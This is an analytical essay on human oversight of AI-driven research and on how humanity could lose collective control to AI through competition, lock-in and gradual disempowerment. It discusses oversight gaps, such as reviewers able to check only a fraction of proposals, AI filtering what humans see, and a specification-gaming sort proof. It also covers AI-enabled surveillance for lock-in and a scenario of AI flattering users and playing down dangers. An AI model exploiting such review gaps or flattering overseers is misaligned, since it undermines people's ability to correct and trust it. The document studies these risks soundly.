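Aghion and Tirole also consider managers with too many subordinates to supervise each one closely, which gives the subordinates real authority. A laboratory with more AI proposals than its staff can review is in the same position. Suppose its AI systems produce 1,000 proposals a week and its researchers can properly assess 50. If the researchers approve the other 950 unread, they have real authority over only 5% of the decisions. They could keep control of what goes ahead by rejecting everything they haven't read, but a rival that approved more proposals might then overtake them.

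Checking a random 50 of the 1,000 proposals would be a reasonable compromise if the faults were common. If a fifth were bad, the researchers would find about ten bad ones and know they had a problem. But if only one were disastrous, they would have a 5% chance of seeing it.

The theory applies imperfectly to AI. In the original model, subordinates put less effort into proposals when their manager often overrules them, so a firm can gain from managers who are too busy to interfere. An AI system presumably doesn't reduce its effort when overruled, which removes one reason to leave it alone. The model also assumes that the manager knows c, which measures how closely the subordinate's interests match her own. She can judge this from an employee's pay and career prospects, but with AI it is often one of the things she is trying to find out. If c were low enough for the proposals to do harm on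 average, she should reject any she couldn't check herself.

### What people can check without understanding it

People can sometimes have real authority without following the whole argument, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people can quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 and 97 do.

Machine-verified proofs, such as those written in Lean, are the clearest case in research of work that people can rely on without trusting its author. Once a computer has verified a thousand-page proof, a mathematician can use it without reading it.

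But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose a company asks AI for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that discards the list and returns an empty one meets this requirement, and the proof would pass. The person who wrote the requirement forgot to add that the output must contain the same items as the input. A statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so checking it takes less time, but the checker has to know what was meant to be proved. The apparent mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its code shows that this step can go wrong even for a famous problem.

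Experiments with a numerical score have the same weakness. Anyone with the data from Anthropic's supervision project could confirm the agents' high score, but the score didn't guarantee that their method would work on the models Anthropic sells.

Other results can't be checked quickly. Whether a theory explains anything, or one disease deserves more money than another, is a matter of judgement. Other questions take years to answer, and Anthropic acknowledges that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. If a side effect takes ten years to appear and AI improves the drug every year, patients will have used ten versions before anyone knows about the first version's side effect. Laboratory measurements can give earlier warnings, but researchers need long-term observations to learn which measurements to trust.

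### How much people can review

Most of the recent evidence on how people supervise AI research comes from the AI companies. In a 2025 survey by Anthropic, most employees said they could "fully delegate" between 0 and 20% of their work to Claude. The rest needed active supervision. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Both results suggest that supervisors were contributing to the work rather than just approving it. But OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which are probably the hardest to review.

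Anthropic also reports that its staff have corrected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year, which it takes as a sign that Claude's code works. Staff who had stopped reading carefully would also make fewer corrections, so the trend alone doesn't show whether Claude's work has improved or their review has weakened.

Some evidence suggests that AI can catch mistakes that people miss. Anthropic now has Claude automatically review proposed changes to its software. When the company tested this on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the test can't show whether Claude or people review code better overall. A fair comparison would also count the bugs that people catch and Claude misses, and Claude's false alarms.

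The amount of work to review is growing quickly. By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI did 3.1 days of work for each day worked by a person in its research organisation. At Anthropic, the ratio for agents directed by staff was about six to one. Business Today reports that the share of interactive sessions there spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) reports that meetings at the company take 20% more time than a year earlier, partly because staff now meet to validate decisions that one person used to make alone.

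Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that Anthropic's study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy, rather than waiting for people, matters to the business. If people use the delay to think about what an agent has done, cutting it would speed up research but leave less time for review.

More time for checking would not solve every problem, because people pay less attention to checks that rarely find anything. Inc. Russia quotes a professor at Drexel University who calls this a hidden risk of AI at work. After a system has run reliably for months, an employee may be used to checks that don't change the result, but the company still expects them to step in when the system fails. Research on automation bias has found that people overlook problems or follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it.

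Companies also use AI to choose which work people review. At Anthropic, a monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Even if staff judge those 50 well, they depend on AI to have picked the right ones. The system looks for dangerous behaviour rather than poor science, but a laboratory with thousands of results a week might well sort them similarly.

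### Steering through goals and tests

One view is that people can direct AI as they already direct experts. A health minister can fund vaccine research without being able to design a vaccine. She sets the goal, asks for trials, gets a second opinion and stops the funding if the vaccine doesn't work. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, researchers who spend most of their time setting directions could each steer far more work than before. Experts can also still recognise inadequate work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

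AI could also make review easier. A person who would never find the error in a long analysis may be able to confirm it once a second AI system points it out. The benefit depends on how different the two systems are. If each independently misses 10% of errors, only 1% get past both, but if they learned from the same data and miss the same errors, 10% still do.

The opposing view is that steering fails once machines also propose the goals and tests. The minister can rely on her experts partly because other experts, who don't work for them, understand the field and would object to a badly designed trial. If AI suggests the question, writes and runs the test, and reviews the result, people may have no independent grounds for objecting. Working with AI has already given Anthropic's staff far more ideas and initiatives than they can pursue, and Claude's suggestions for the next step in a project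 have been improving. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company uses AI to evaluate AI's work in its index and acknowledges the risk of doing so.

The two views disagree mainly about whether people will still have an outside check on the proposals, and less about who writes them. A minister can safely accept an AI system's suggestion to work on malaria if she can later see whether fewer people die of it. She is much less able to judge the result if the system also proposes to measure success by a new biological indicator that only other AI systems can interpret. People should therefore be able to steer research through goals and tests for longest where outcomes are easy to observe and they agree on what they want. This kind of steering is likely to fail earlier in AI safety research, where a test may not show how a system will behave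 once people rely on it.

Human oversight of research depends on a supply of people who can judge it, a skill that scientists have mostly learned by doing research. At Anthropic, junior employees fell from 27% of new technical hires at the beginning of 2025 to 9% by autumn 2026. One company's hiring is weak evidence about science as a whole, and its senior staff can review AI's work for many years yet. But if other laboratories made the same shift, they would need another way to train future reviewers.

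## What human control of civilisation's development would mean

Human control of civilisation's development means people's collective ability to influence where technology and institutions are heading over decades and centuries, and to change course when the results are bad. Steering research through goals and tests is a small part of this ability. People can only lose control if they already have some, and it isn't obvious how much they have.

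### Personal freedom, power and collective control

Collective control is different from individuals running their own lives and from some people holding power over the rest. Each can exist without the others, though they are easy to confuse.

If every fisher on a coast decides how much to catch, together they may wipe out the fish. They all run their own lives and nobody rules them, but none of them chose this outcome and none can prevent it alone. A world dictator with a loyal police force would leave everyone else with little freedom and no way to correct his mistakes. An assembly whose members change every month by lottery could decide everyone's job, diet and home. The population would then direct its own future without a lasting ruler, but people would have hardly any personal freedom.

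Writers on the subject don't always distinguish control by a few people from control by everyone. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023) contrasts a chosen future with an "evolutionary" one, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. In Assadi's sense, humanity has chosen its future even if only a small group of people once decided what goals to give the machines that run everything. That group would have power, but this would be collective control only if everyone else could later overrule the group.

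Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe collective control as a practical ability, exercised through institutions, to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. It doesn't require anyone to approve every decision, and it's compatible with compromise and with competition under agreed rules, as in elections. A rough test is whether things would have gone differently if most people had wanted something else.

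### Has humanity ever had it?

For most of history, humans probably did not control how civilisation developed. Farming, for example, yields more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease, so Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen the change. Some families may have been glad to plant crops, but a family that preferred foraging couldn't stop its neighbours from farming, and no Stone Age community could organise a worldwide decision.

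The modern record is more mixed. Governments agreed to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although no world authority could force them to. Very different countries have adopted similar rules on human cloning. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi thinks these restrictions make those countries less competitive.

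Humanity has therefore steered particular technologies, sometimes for decades, without having reliable control over its general direction. None of these technologies was expected to give a decisive military or economic advantage to a country that ignored the rules, so they are weak evidence of whether countries could restrain a technology that would.

### Does technology set its own course?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along its own path and society has to adapt. Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, examined Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. He found in it the claims that technologies appear in a fixed order and that each brings a particular kind of society with it.

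Heilbroner supports the idea of a fixed order with three observations. Several people often make the same discovery at about the same time. Progress comes in small steps, so nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. And scientists can often predict broadly what will be possible decades later. He attributes this order to each step needing the knowledge and skills of earlier ones. For example, Hero of Alexandria described a steam device in antiquity, but a steam industry had to wait until metalworkers could make a piston that fitted its cylinder.

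This is good evidence that societies can't skip steps, but much weaker evidence that they must take every step they can. Heilbroner limits his claim to societies that want to develop such technology. Simultaneous discovery does make restraint harder, because if one laboratory holds back, another will probably find the same thing soon, so restraint has to be collective. But there are often several ways to reach the same end, which leaves room for choice. A list that Heilbroner quotes includes 21 means of flying and 20 or 30 methods of birth control.

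His other claim, about the kind of society a technology brings, has clearer counterexamples. MacKenzie, a sociologist, cites work by the historian Marc Bloch suggesting that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because central water-mills made it easier to collect dues. The Soviet Union had factories much like those of capitalist countries, but no capitalists. Heilbroner accepts only a "soft determinism", in which machinery strongly influences what kinds of workers and supervisors an economy needs but doesn't determine who rules. He expected computers to bring technicians and bureaucrats, but declined to predict whether those people would serve capitalists or communist officials.

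Other writers trace the problem to people's habits. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that once people judge every method by its efficiency, they have little left to decide. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described how people adjust their aims to suit the technical systems they have built. On both accounts, people might still be able to resist, though doing so may require sacrifices. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the AI industry benefits from making its present course look inevitable. This doesn't make the claim of inevitability false, but people who think they can't change anything are unlikely to try.

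Japan's restraint on guns worked until outsiders arrived. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) recounts that Japan suppressed guns almost completely while it was largely isolated. After an American fleet visited in 1853, the government wanted guns again, presumably because it feared better-armed foreigners.

### The argument from competition

The Japanese case illustrates a general argument. When a practice makes a group richer or stronger, groups that adopt it displace the others, or the others copy it to survive. If this continues for long enough, selection determines which practices remain, whether or not anybody wanted them. This can happen even if every group makes sensible choices along the way.

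The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this argument to the far future in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Digital minds, for example, could copy themselves quickly, and those that cared only about work might outnumber those that also cared about music or friendship. Competition would then have changed what the world's inhabitants want, and if they later ended the competition and chose their future together, they would choose according to those changed values.

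The argument depends on a practice staying advantageous long enough to spread. Suppose a group starts with 1% of the world's resources, and a practice makes its resources grow 1% a year faster than everyone else's. The group would take about 460 years to reach half. If new technology makes the practice useless after 50 years, the group's share will have risen only to 1.6%. Assadi suggests that fast technological change is one reason costly customs survive today, and that they may not survive if technology eventually stops changing. Automated research would make conditions change faster, leaving practices less time to spread, but it could also widen the gaps between groups, so that practices spread faster. With a 10% advantage, the same group would reach half in 48 years.

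Spare wealth also lets a society keep costly customs. Assadi thinks this may be temporary, because if there is a limit to what people can produce from fixed resources, population growth could eventually bring everyone back to subsistence. The earlier projections of a shrinking human population make this seem remote, though it would be less remote for minds that can copy themselves.

Competition can also favour cooperation. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, cites multicellular organisms and human societies as examples, and considers it unclear whether competition or deliberate government will decide the future. Well-organised states can cooperate internally and still compete with one another. *Intelligence or Evolution?* observes that when people want something to happen, it very often does. But people can each plan well without controlling their combined effect. Even if each fisher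 on the coast plans every trip perfectly, the fish will still run out.

### Is a world authority the only way out?

Bostrom (2004) argued that controlling civilisation's development would require a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and control the world's major features. A world government is the obvious example.

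A world government could form by agreement or by conquest, and uneven growth could make conquest easier. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and that a similar jump could take a country from 15% to 95%. If a country with 15% grew 30% a year while the rest of the world grew 3%, it would reach 95% in about 20 years. Conquest would end the competition between states, but the conquering government would have little reason to give everyone else a say.

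Assadi considers two alternatives to a world government. One is strong coordination between independent groups. In the 1970s, for example, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one spot a day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves.

States find this harder, because they can hide their strength and break their promises. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, the first would win a war with 70% probability, and fighting would cost each side 10. The first can expect 60 from a war and the second 20, so both would prefer any deal that gives the first between 60 and 80. But if the second state secretly believes it has a 60% chance of winning, it will hold out for at least 50. The first still wants at least 60, so no deal satisfies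 both. Better ways to verify claims about strength without revealing military secrets would help. States could still break their promises unless something enforced the deal. Finnveden and colleagues speculate that states could jointly build AI systems to do so.

Assadi's other alternative is a strong advantage for defence over attack, which would let each community live as it likes without fear of conquest. North Korea's output is about a twentieth of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. But an advantage for defence would protect local choices more than collective control, because a well-defended community couldn't stop its neighbours from building something dangerous. Its own rulers might also be impossible to remove.

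World government, strong coordination or strong defence could each conceivably prevent an evolutionary future, but none of them guarantees that people will be in control. Assadi uses the three to set a minimum for the probability of such a future. Suppose someone gives world government a 30% chance, strong coordination a 40% chance if there is no world government, and strong defence a 30% chance if there is neither. The chance of having none of them is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 29%. This is a minimum only if uncontrolled competition always leads somewhere that almost nobody would have chosen, and it might sometimes lead somewhere people like.

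### How a society could become permanent

Both competition and deliberate choice could lead to lock-in, a state in which people can no longer realistically change some feature of society, such as who rules or by what values. The writer Holden Karnofsky argued in 2021 that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, though he called his case "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. Finnveden and colleagues have since made a more detailed case. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, and argue in four steps.

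First, AGI could preserve goals precisely. A stored AI system could answer questions about the values of the people who built it, whereas nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think of a new technology. Keeping several digital copies also makes errors very rare. If each of three copies has a one in 1,000 chance of damage between checks, the chance that at least two are damaged is about three in a million. With five copies, the chance of losing the majority is about one in 100 million. These odds hold only if the damage is independent, so the copies would need to be far apart.

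Second, an institution could rely on AI systems that share its goals. Past regimes depended on soldiers and officials who could change sides, and on leaders who died. AI systems could do the work of all three, and they wouldn't age.

Third, the institution could stop its goals from drifting as its AI systems learned. It could regularly reset the systems to an earlier state, have unchanged copies check their decisions, and take majority votes. If an argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could ban that argument. In the extreme case, it could halt all progress in philosophy and technology.

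Fourth, an institution that already dominated the world could defeat any threat. It could keep copies of everything it needed all over the Earth, so only a global catastrophe could destroy it. It could also use AI to watch everyone. In 2022, renting computing power similar to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, so watching one person constantly would have cost about $88,000 a year. If the price fell a hundredfold, that would drop to $880.

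Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that it's feasible and don't estimate how likely anyone is to build it.

The second step depends on solving AI alignment, the still unsolved problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a dominant institution would face an easier version, since it could use slow, expensive methods and ban more capable rivals. They also expect that failed alignment would probably lead to rule by AI systems with the wrong goals rather than a return to ordinary politics.

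Even with aligned AI, an institution would have a 90% chance of lasting a million years only if its risk of collapse stayed below about one in ten million per year. A few decades of experience couldn't show that the risk was that low, and simulated crises would cover only the dangers that somebody had thought of. Copies of the same AI system could share a flaw, in which case a majority vote among them wouldn't help. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they can't exclude every source of drift and that centralised power might be more vulnerable to hacking.

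The fourth step assumes dominance from the start, which is probably the hardest condition to meet. But an institution wouldn't need to be permanent at first. It could secure itself for a few decades and use that time to become more stable. Even a 0.1% chance each year of entering a state it can't leave gives a society a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years.

Keeping collective control may require some stability. For example, a constitution that permanently guaranteed free elections would lock in people's ability to change everything else. Finnveden and colleagues suggest institutions like this, which resist all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection.

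### Delegated control and lost control

People can hand decisions to AI without permanently losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish delegation that people can still revise from permanent disempowerment, in which people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. People could be healthy, numerous and rich in either case.

Suppose a city lets an AI system run its water supply. As long as the city's engineers can operate the pumps and the council can end the arrangement, the city has only delegated control. If the engineers retire and nobody replaces them, the city loses control, but it could recover it by training new engineers, which would take five years. The loss would be permanent if the system also controlled the courts, the police and the training colleges, and used them to block every attempt to change the arrangement.

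Claims of permanent loss need more evidence than claims of dependence. Anyone who makes one has to explain what would keep blocking recovery. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, neither a failure to recover by a certain date nor a low estimated chance of recovery proves that recovery is impossible. Drills could test part of this in advance. If the city's engineers ran the pumps by hand for a week every year, the council would know whether it could still take over.

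A drill can't test whether the city could afford to run its water supply by hand permanently. If doing so doubled the cost, and businesses moved to cities that kept their AI systems, the council might never switch its system off, even though it had every legal right to. Control can be lost this way without a hostile machine or a dictator, and the loss would last as long as the other cities kept their systems on.

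## How people could lose influence without being overthrown

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that whole societies could lose control of their institutions even if nobody plans it and AI systems don't seek power. It would be enough for companies, governments and individuals to keep choosing AI wherever it does a job better or more cheaply than a person. A city, for example, could lose control of its water supply just because running it by hand had become too expensive.

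### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want, though far from all of it. People achieve some of this deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to believe them and pass them on. An institution that treats these people too badly loses the labour, money or support it needs.

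If AI could do people's work, institutions would have less reason to respond to people. Deliberate pressure, such as strikes, would also weaken because employers wouldn't need the strikers. Some companies and governments already profit from things that harm people, and AI would help them do so more effectively. Kulveit and colleagues think this could continue until people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently. In the worst case, people couldn't secure what they need to survive.

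*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares gradual disempowerment with three forms of disempowerment described by the philosopher Adam Bales. In domination, AI systems exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, AI systems mainly decide humanity's future. Gradual disempowerment would probably begin as disenfranchisement, which people might not notice while their lives were comfortable.

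Being useful gives people influence only if they can refuse to cooperate. Slave owners depended completely on the people they enslaved, but used violence to stop them from withholding their work. Usefulness also isn't people's only protection, since most societies look after people who will never be able to work.

### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. People therefore do much of the work and, through what they buy, decide what companies produce. A coffee shop opens because people want coffee and can pay for it, mostly out of their wages.

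If AI replaced most labour, people's spending power would depend on what they owned and what the state gave them. Their influence over production could shrink even if their incomes didn't. A company whose AI chooses suppliers and investments within seconds may outcompete one that waits for a committee to decide. Companies that employ people must also pay minimum wages and payroll taxes and follow safety rules, while using AI involves few equivalent costs.

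Some of the shift could come before AI can do the work. A student who expects AI to replace accountants has little reason to become one. Firms then find fewer accountants to hire, which gives them another reason to pay for AI.

Some historical evidence suggests that higher output doesn't automatically benefit workers. Irwin and colleagues describe how real wages in Britain stagnated between about 1790 and 1830 while output per worker rose quickly. Power looms displaced hand-weavers, who had too little bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Workers eventually found jobs in the new factories, but people displaced by AI couldn't recover that way if machines did the new jobs too.

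### The state

Governments have a financial reason to invest in people who pay taxes. Suppose a government spends $10 billion on schools, which eventually raise people's earnings by $40 billion. At a tax rate of 30% it collects an extra $12 billion, so even a selfish ruler would build them. If AI does most of the work and schooling raises earnings by only $10 billion, the government collects $3 billion and loses $7 billion. It may still build the schools because voters want them.

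*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the same reasoning to employers. A company might run a free laundry service to keep its engineers from leaving, but it wouldn't need to if software did their work.

Governments also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising. AI could do much of their work, and could help governments detect and stop protests before they grew. Citizens would then no longer have revolution as a last resort.

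AI could also draft laws, interpret them and decide cases. Elected politicians would still sign the laws, but they might depend on AI to tell them what the laws meant. No such government exists yet, but *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) conjectures that an institution loses some of its capacity for judgement each time it bypasses people. Citizens would still be able to vote, but they might eventually lack the expertise to challenge the decisions.

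The claim about the past has more support. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for money and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues add that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies about two generations after their autocratic rulers began investing in education and the rule of law. These readings of history are reasonable, but it's hard to separate the effect of a state's needs from the effects of protest, foreign pressure and changing beliefs about rights.

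### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and art as competing to spread. Some, such as recipes and methods of settling disputes, spread because they help people, while others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses. But until now all of them have needed living people, which has limited how harmful they could become. For example, the Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, shrank from several thousand members in the nineteenth century to a handful today.

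If AI systems wrote a doctrine's sermons, discussed them with one another and recruited new followers, the doctrine could keep spreading however much it harmed its believers. AI could also test new messages much faster than people can learn to resist them. The same technology might offer people patient companions and good teachers, so many would have good reasons to let it into their lives.

A chatbot character called Sydney is a small example of a cultural pattern that spreads partly through machines. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as this emotional and occasionally hostile character. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the texts became part of later models' training data. A few lines of prompting could then make even a model from another company, Llama 3.1 405B, behave like Sydney. The character did little harm, and developers now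 usually try to prevent it from appearing. The example shows that AI can help preserve a cultural pattern, but not that such patterns will displace human culture.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be well off but control a shrinking part of the world, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

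Suppose ordinary families own half of a country's wealth, mostly in houses that gain 3% a year, while the other half is in AI companies that grow 30% a year. After ten years the families are about a third richer, but their share of the wealth has fallen to about 9%. Something similar happened to the English aristocracy, which owned much of the land but lost influence to industrial entrepreneurs. Kulveit and colleagues cite this example, from Beren Millidge, as evidence that owning capital may not be enough to keep power when the economy changes quickly.

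| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live comfortably, but most production serves AI systems' activities | People can't afford enough land, energy or food |
| State | Elections continue, but voters and politicians can't follow or change most decisions | The government treats people as a nuisance or a threat, and they can't resist |
| Culture | Human art and customs flourish as a small part of the whole | AI spreads ideas that harm people and manipulates them into accepting them |

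They compare relative cultural disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but their cultures have little influence over the states where these peoples live.

A relative loss can become an absolute one if people and AI compete for the same scarce resources. If people's incomes triple but demand for sites for data centres and power plants raises the price of land tenfold, people can afford less than a third as much land as before. As long as land and energy remain plentiful, people could stay rich while their influence fell.

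### How one loss could cause another

Companies, governments and cultures can restrain one another. Governments regulate companies, and public opinion influences governments. But the same connections can also do harm. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to influence government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI could likewise use some of their profits to win political support for doing so.

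Some remedies could also create new weaknesses. If people lost their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the remedy protects people's incomes only if the state continues to serve them. Giving voters more power would help ensure that it does, but would also make the state more vulnerable to manipulation of voters' beliefs.

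Whether these effects lead to a complete loss of influence depends on their strength, which nobody has measured. Suppose people's economic influence falls by 10%, and half of any loss in one area, economic or political, carries over to the other. Political influence then falls by 5%, which reduces economic influence by another 2.5%, and so on. The losses level off at about 13% for economic influence and 7% for political influence. If every loss carried over in full, the decline would continue round after round.

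Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline. People in these scenarios slide towards catastrophe with little opposition, which is not how societies usually respond to major change. Jedlička compares expectations about AI to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. People who expect to lose control to AI might similarly strike, pass new laws or fight one another long before AI could take control.

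People seem likely to resist losing influence, so the decline probably wouldn't be smooth. But Jedlička's historical comparisons don't show that resistance would succeed, and a violent conflict over AI could itself leave fewer people with power.

### What oil states can tell us

Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government that lives on AI revenue to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a source such as oil instead of from taxing its people. Such a government has less need to bargain with taxpayers and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Saudi Arabia, for example, doesn't tax its citizens' wages and gives them free health care, but they don't elect a national government. The citizens' position is closer to relative disempowerment than to absolute disempowerment.

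Political scientists disagree about whether oil causes this. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) found that, among 113 countries, those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that they didn't generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil. Many oil states had authoritarian rulers before anyone found the oil, so a simple comparison between countries can exaggerate oil's effect.

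The political claim is also separate from the economic version of the resource curse, in which oil and gas production crowds out manufacturing. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, argues that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway doesn't support the economic version. This is a reason to doubt that natural wealth always damages an economy, but it isn't evidence about whether rulers who no longer need taxes neglect their citizens.

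Norway is the best-known country to have become rich from oil and stayed democratic. According to *The Nordic Exception*, a 1909 law established state control over natural resources about sixty years before companies found oil there. Norway later put its oil revenue into a public fund and adopted a rule for how much the government could spend. Its experience suggests that strong institutions can survive a large new source of income if they exist before the money arrives. Irwin and colleagues similarly want governments to adopt a tax on AI use before those governments lose their reasons to care about citizens.

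Despite its oil wealth, Norway still taxes its people and relies on them to run its hospitals, courts and army. Even the least democratic oil states need human police officers and officials. No government has yet been able to do without almost everyone, so AI could affect people's influence much more than oil has.

The comparison with oil states is also imperfect because an oil field keeps its value without constant invention, whereas AI companies have to keep up with rivals who are building something better. A government that relied on AI revenue might therefore feel more pressure than an oil state to reinvest the money instead of spending it on citizens.

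### Would owners and voters lose control?

The most detailed reply to Kulveit and colleagues is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough. He agrees that wages would disappear but expects people to keep owning the machines. He argues that if AI systems can't own property, all the income goes to people, who can have AI invest it for them. Davidson sees no reason why competition would favour AI that owns itself, since an owner could let AI run a business unsupervised and still collect the profit.

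Legal ownership doesn't always bring control. The British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but he can't decide how to spend it. This example also counts against the idea that power can be lost quietly, because Parliament won its position partly through a civil war and the execution of Charles I. Shareholders are a more encouraging example, since most know little about how their companies work and still receive dividends.

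The bigger problem is that property is secure only if the state is willing to protect it. Unlike a worker, a person with no way to earn wages can't rebuild lost savings. Ownership would therefore protect people only if courts and governments stayed on their side, and whether they would is the point in dispute.

Voters would also still have legal rights. Pensioners have considerable political influence without working, because parties want their votes, so a group can do well without being economically useful. But pensioners live among working relatives who expect to retire too, and human officials pay out their pensions. Their example is weaker evidence about a society in which nobody's work is needed, including that of officials and police.

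AI might instead make citizens more powerful. Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI system that represents their political interests, and Kulveit and colleagues recommend research on a similar idea. Such a system could read every proposed law and explain how each would affect its user. Letting it make some decisions could give a person more control, much as hiring a good lawyer does. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, similarly finds that deferring to AI isn't inherently disempowering, but becomes harmful when it leads people to a distorted view of reality or to value judgements that aren't really their own.

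How much a person's AI helps them depends on what AI the other side has. Suppose a woman uses AI to challenge a decision about her benefits, and the ministry uses AI to defend it. Both systems do what their users want, but the ministry's system may also have helped to write the rules. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if every AI system followed its instructions, because many of those instructions would come from institutions.

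Davidson finds it hard to see how everyone could lose influence this way. The leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies could ask truthful AI systems where events were heading, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that if developers had solved alignment, the disempowerment of all humans would be about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. His reasoning seems right about those at the top, who would have the means and a strong motive to protect themselves.

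Davidson also builds a stronger version of the argument he is criticising. In this version, about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries compete, and their AI systems don't seek power but don't fully serve people either. People who hand more resources to these systems get ahead of those who don't. They adopt beliefs that justify this, and come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the dangers. Those who insist on the truth become a shrinking minority. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected, although every step is speculative.

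Whether people keep their influence also depends heavily on competition, but companies that attend to human interests aren't always at a disadvantage. Suppose a company pays a supervisor $100,000 a year to oversee AI work worth $10 million. This adds 1% to its costs, which customers might gladly pay for a safer product. But if the supervisor takes a week to approve decisions that a rival's AI makes in an hour, the company may lose its customers. A national law requiring all companies to supervise AI work would remove the disadvantage within that country, but foreign rivals could still gain from ignoring it.

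Davidson's remaining practical objection is that a slow problem leaves time to respond. That is an advantage over a sudden takeover if people notice the problem. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how much of the most popular culture people still create. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no formal framework clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI. Without one, people could disagree for years about whether disempowerment was happening.

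Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, asks whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power would be bad. People don't generally regret that the aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution. But the aristocrats' power went to other people, so the comparison holds only if a transfer to AI would be equally acceptable. That depends on what the AI systems would value and whether their welfare matters, and explaining how power shifts doesn't answer either question.

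### Concentration of power

Even if humanity as a whole kept control, most people could lose their share of it. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human influence with a number between 0 and 1, and note that such a number doesn't measure how the influence is divided among people. It could be high both in a democracy and in a world that a few people ran for their own benefit.

Automated research could help a company or state pull ahead of everyone else. Suppose one company is a year ahead of its rival, and automating research doubles the pace of progress. In the year before the rival automates too, the leader makes as much progress as used to take two years. The gap in ability has then doubled, although the rival is still a year behind. If research keeps accelerating, the gap in ability keeps growing, and a year's lead could become decisive.

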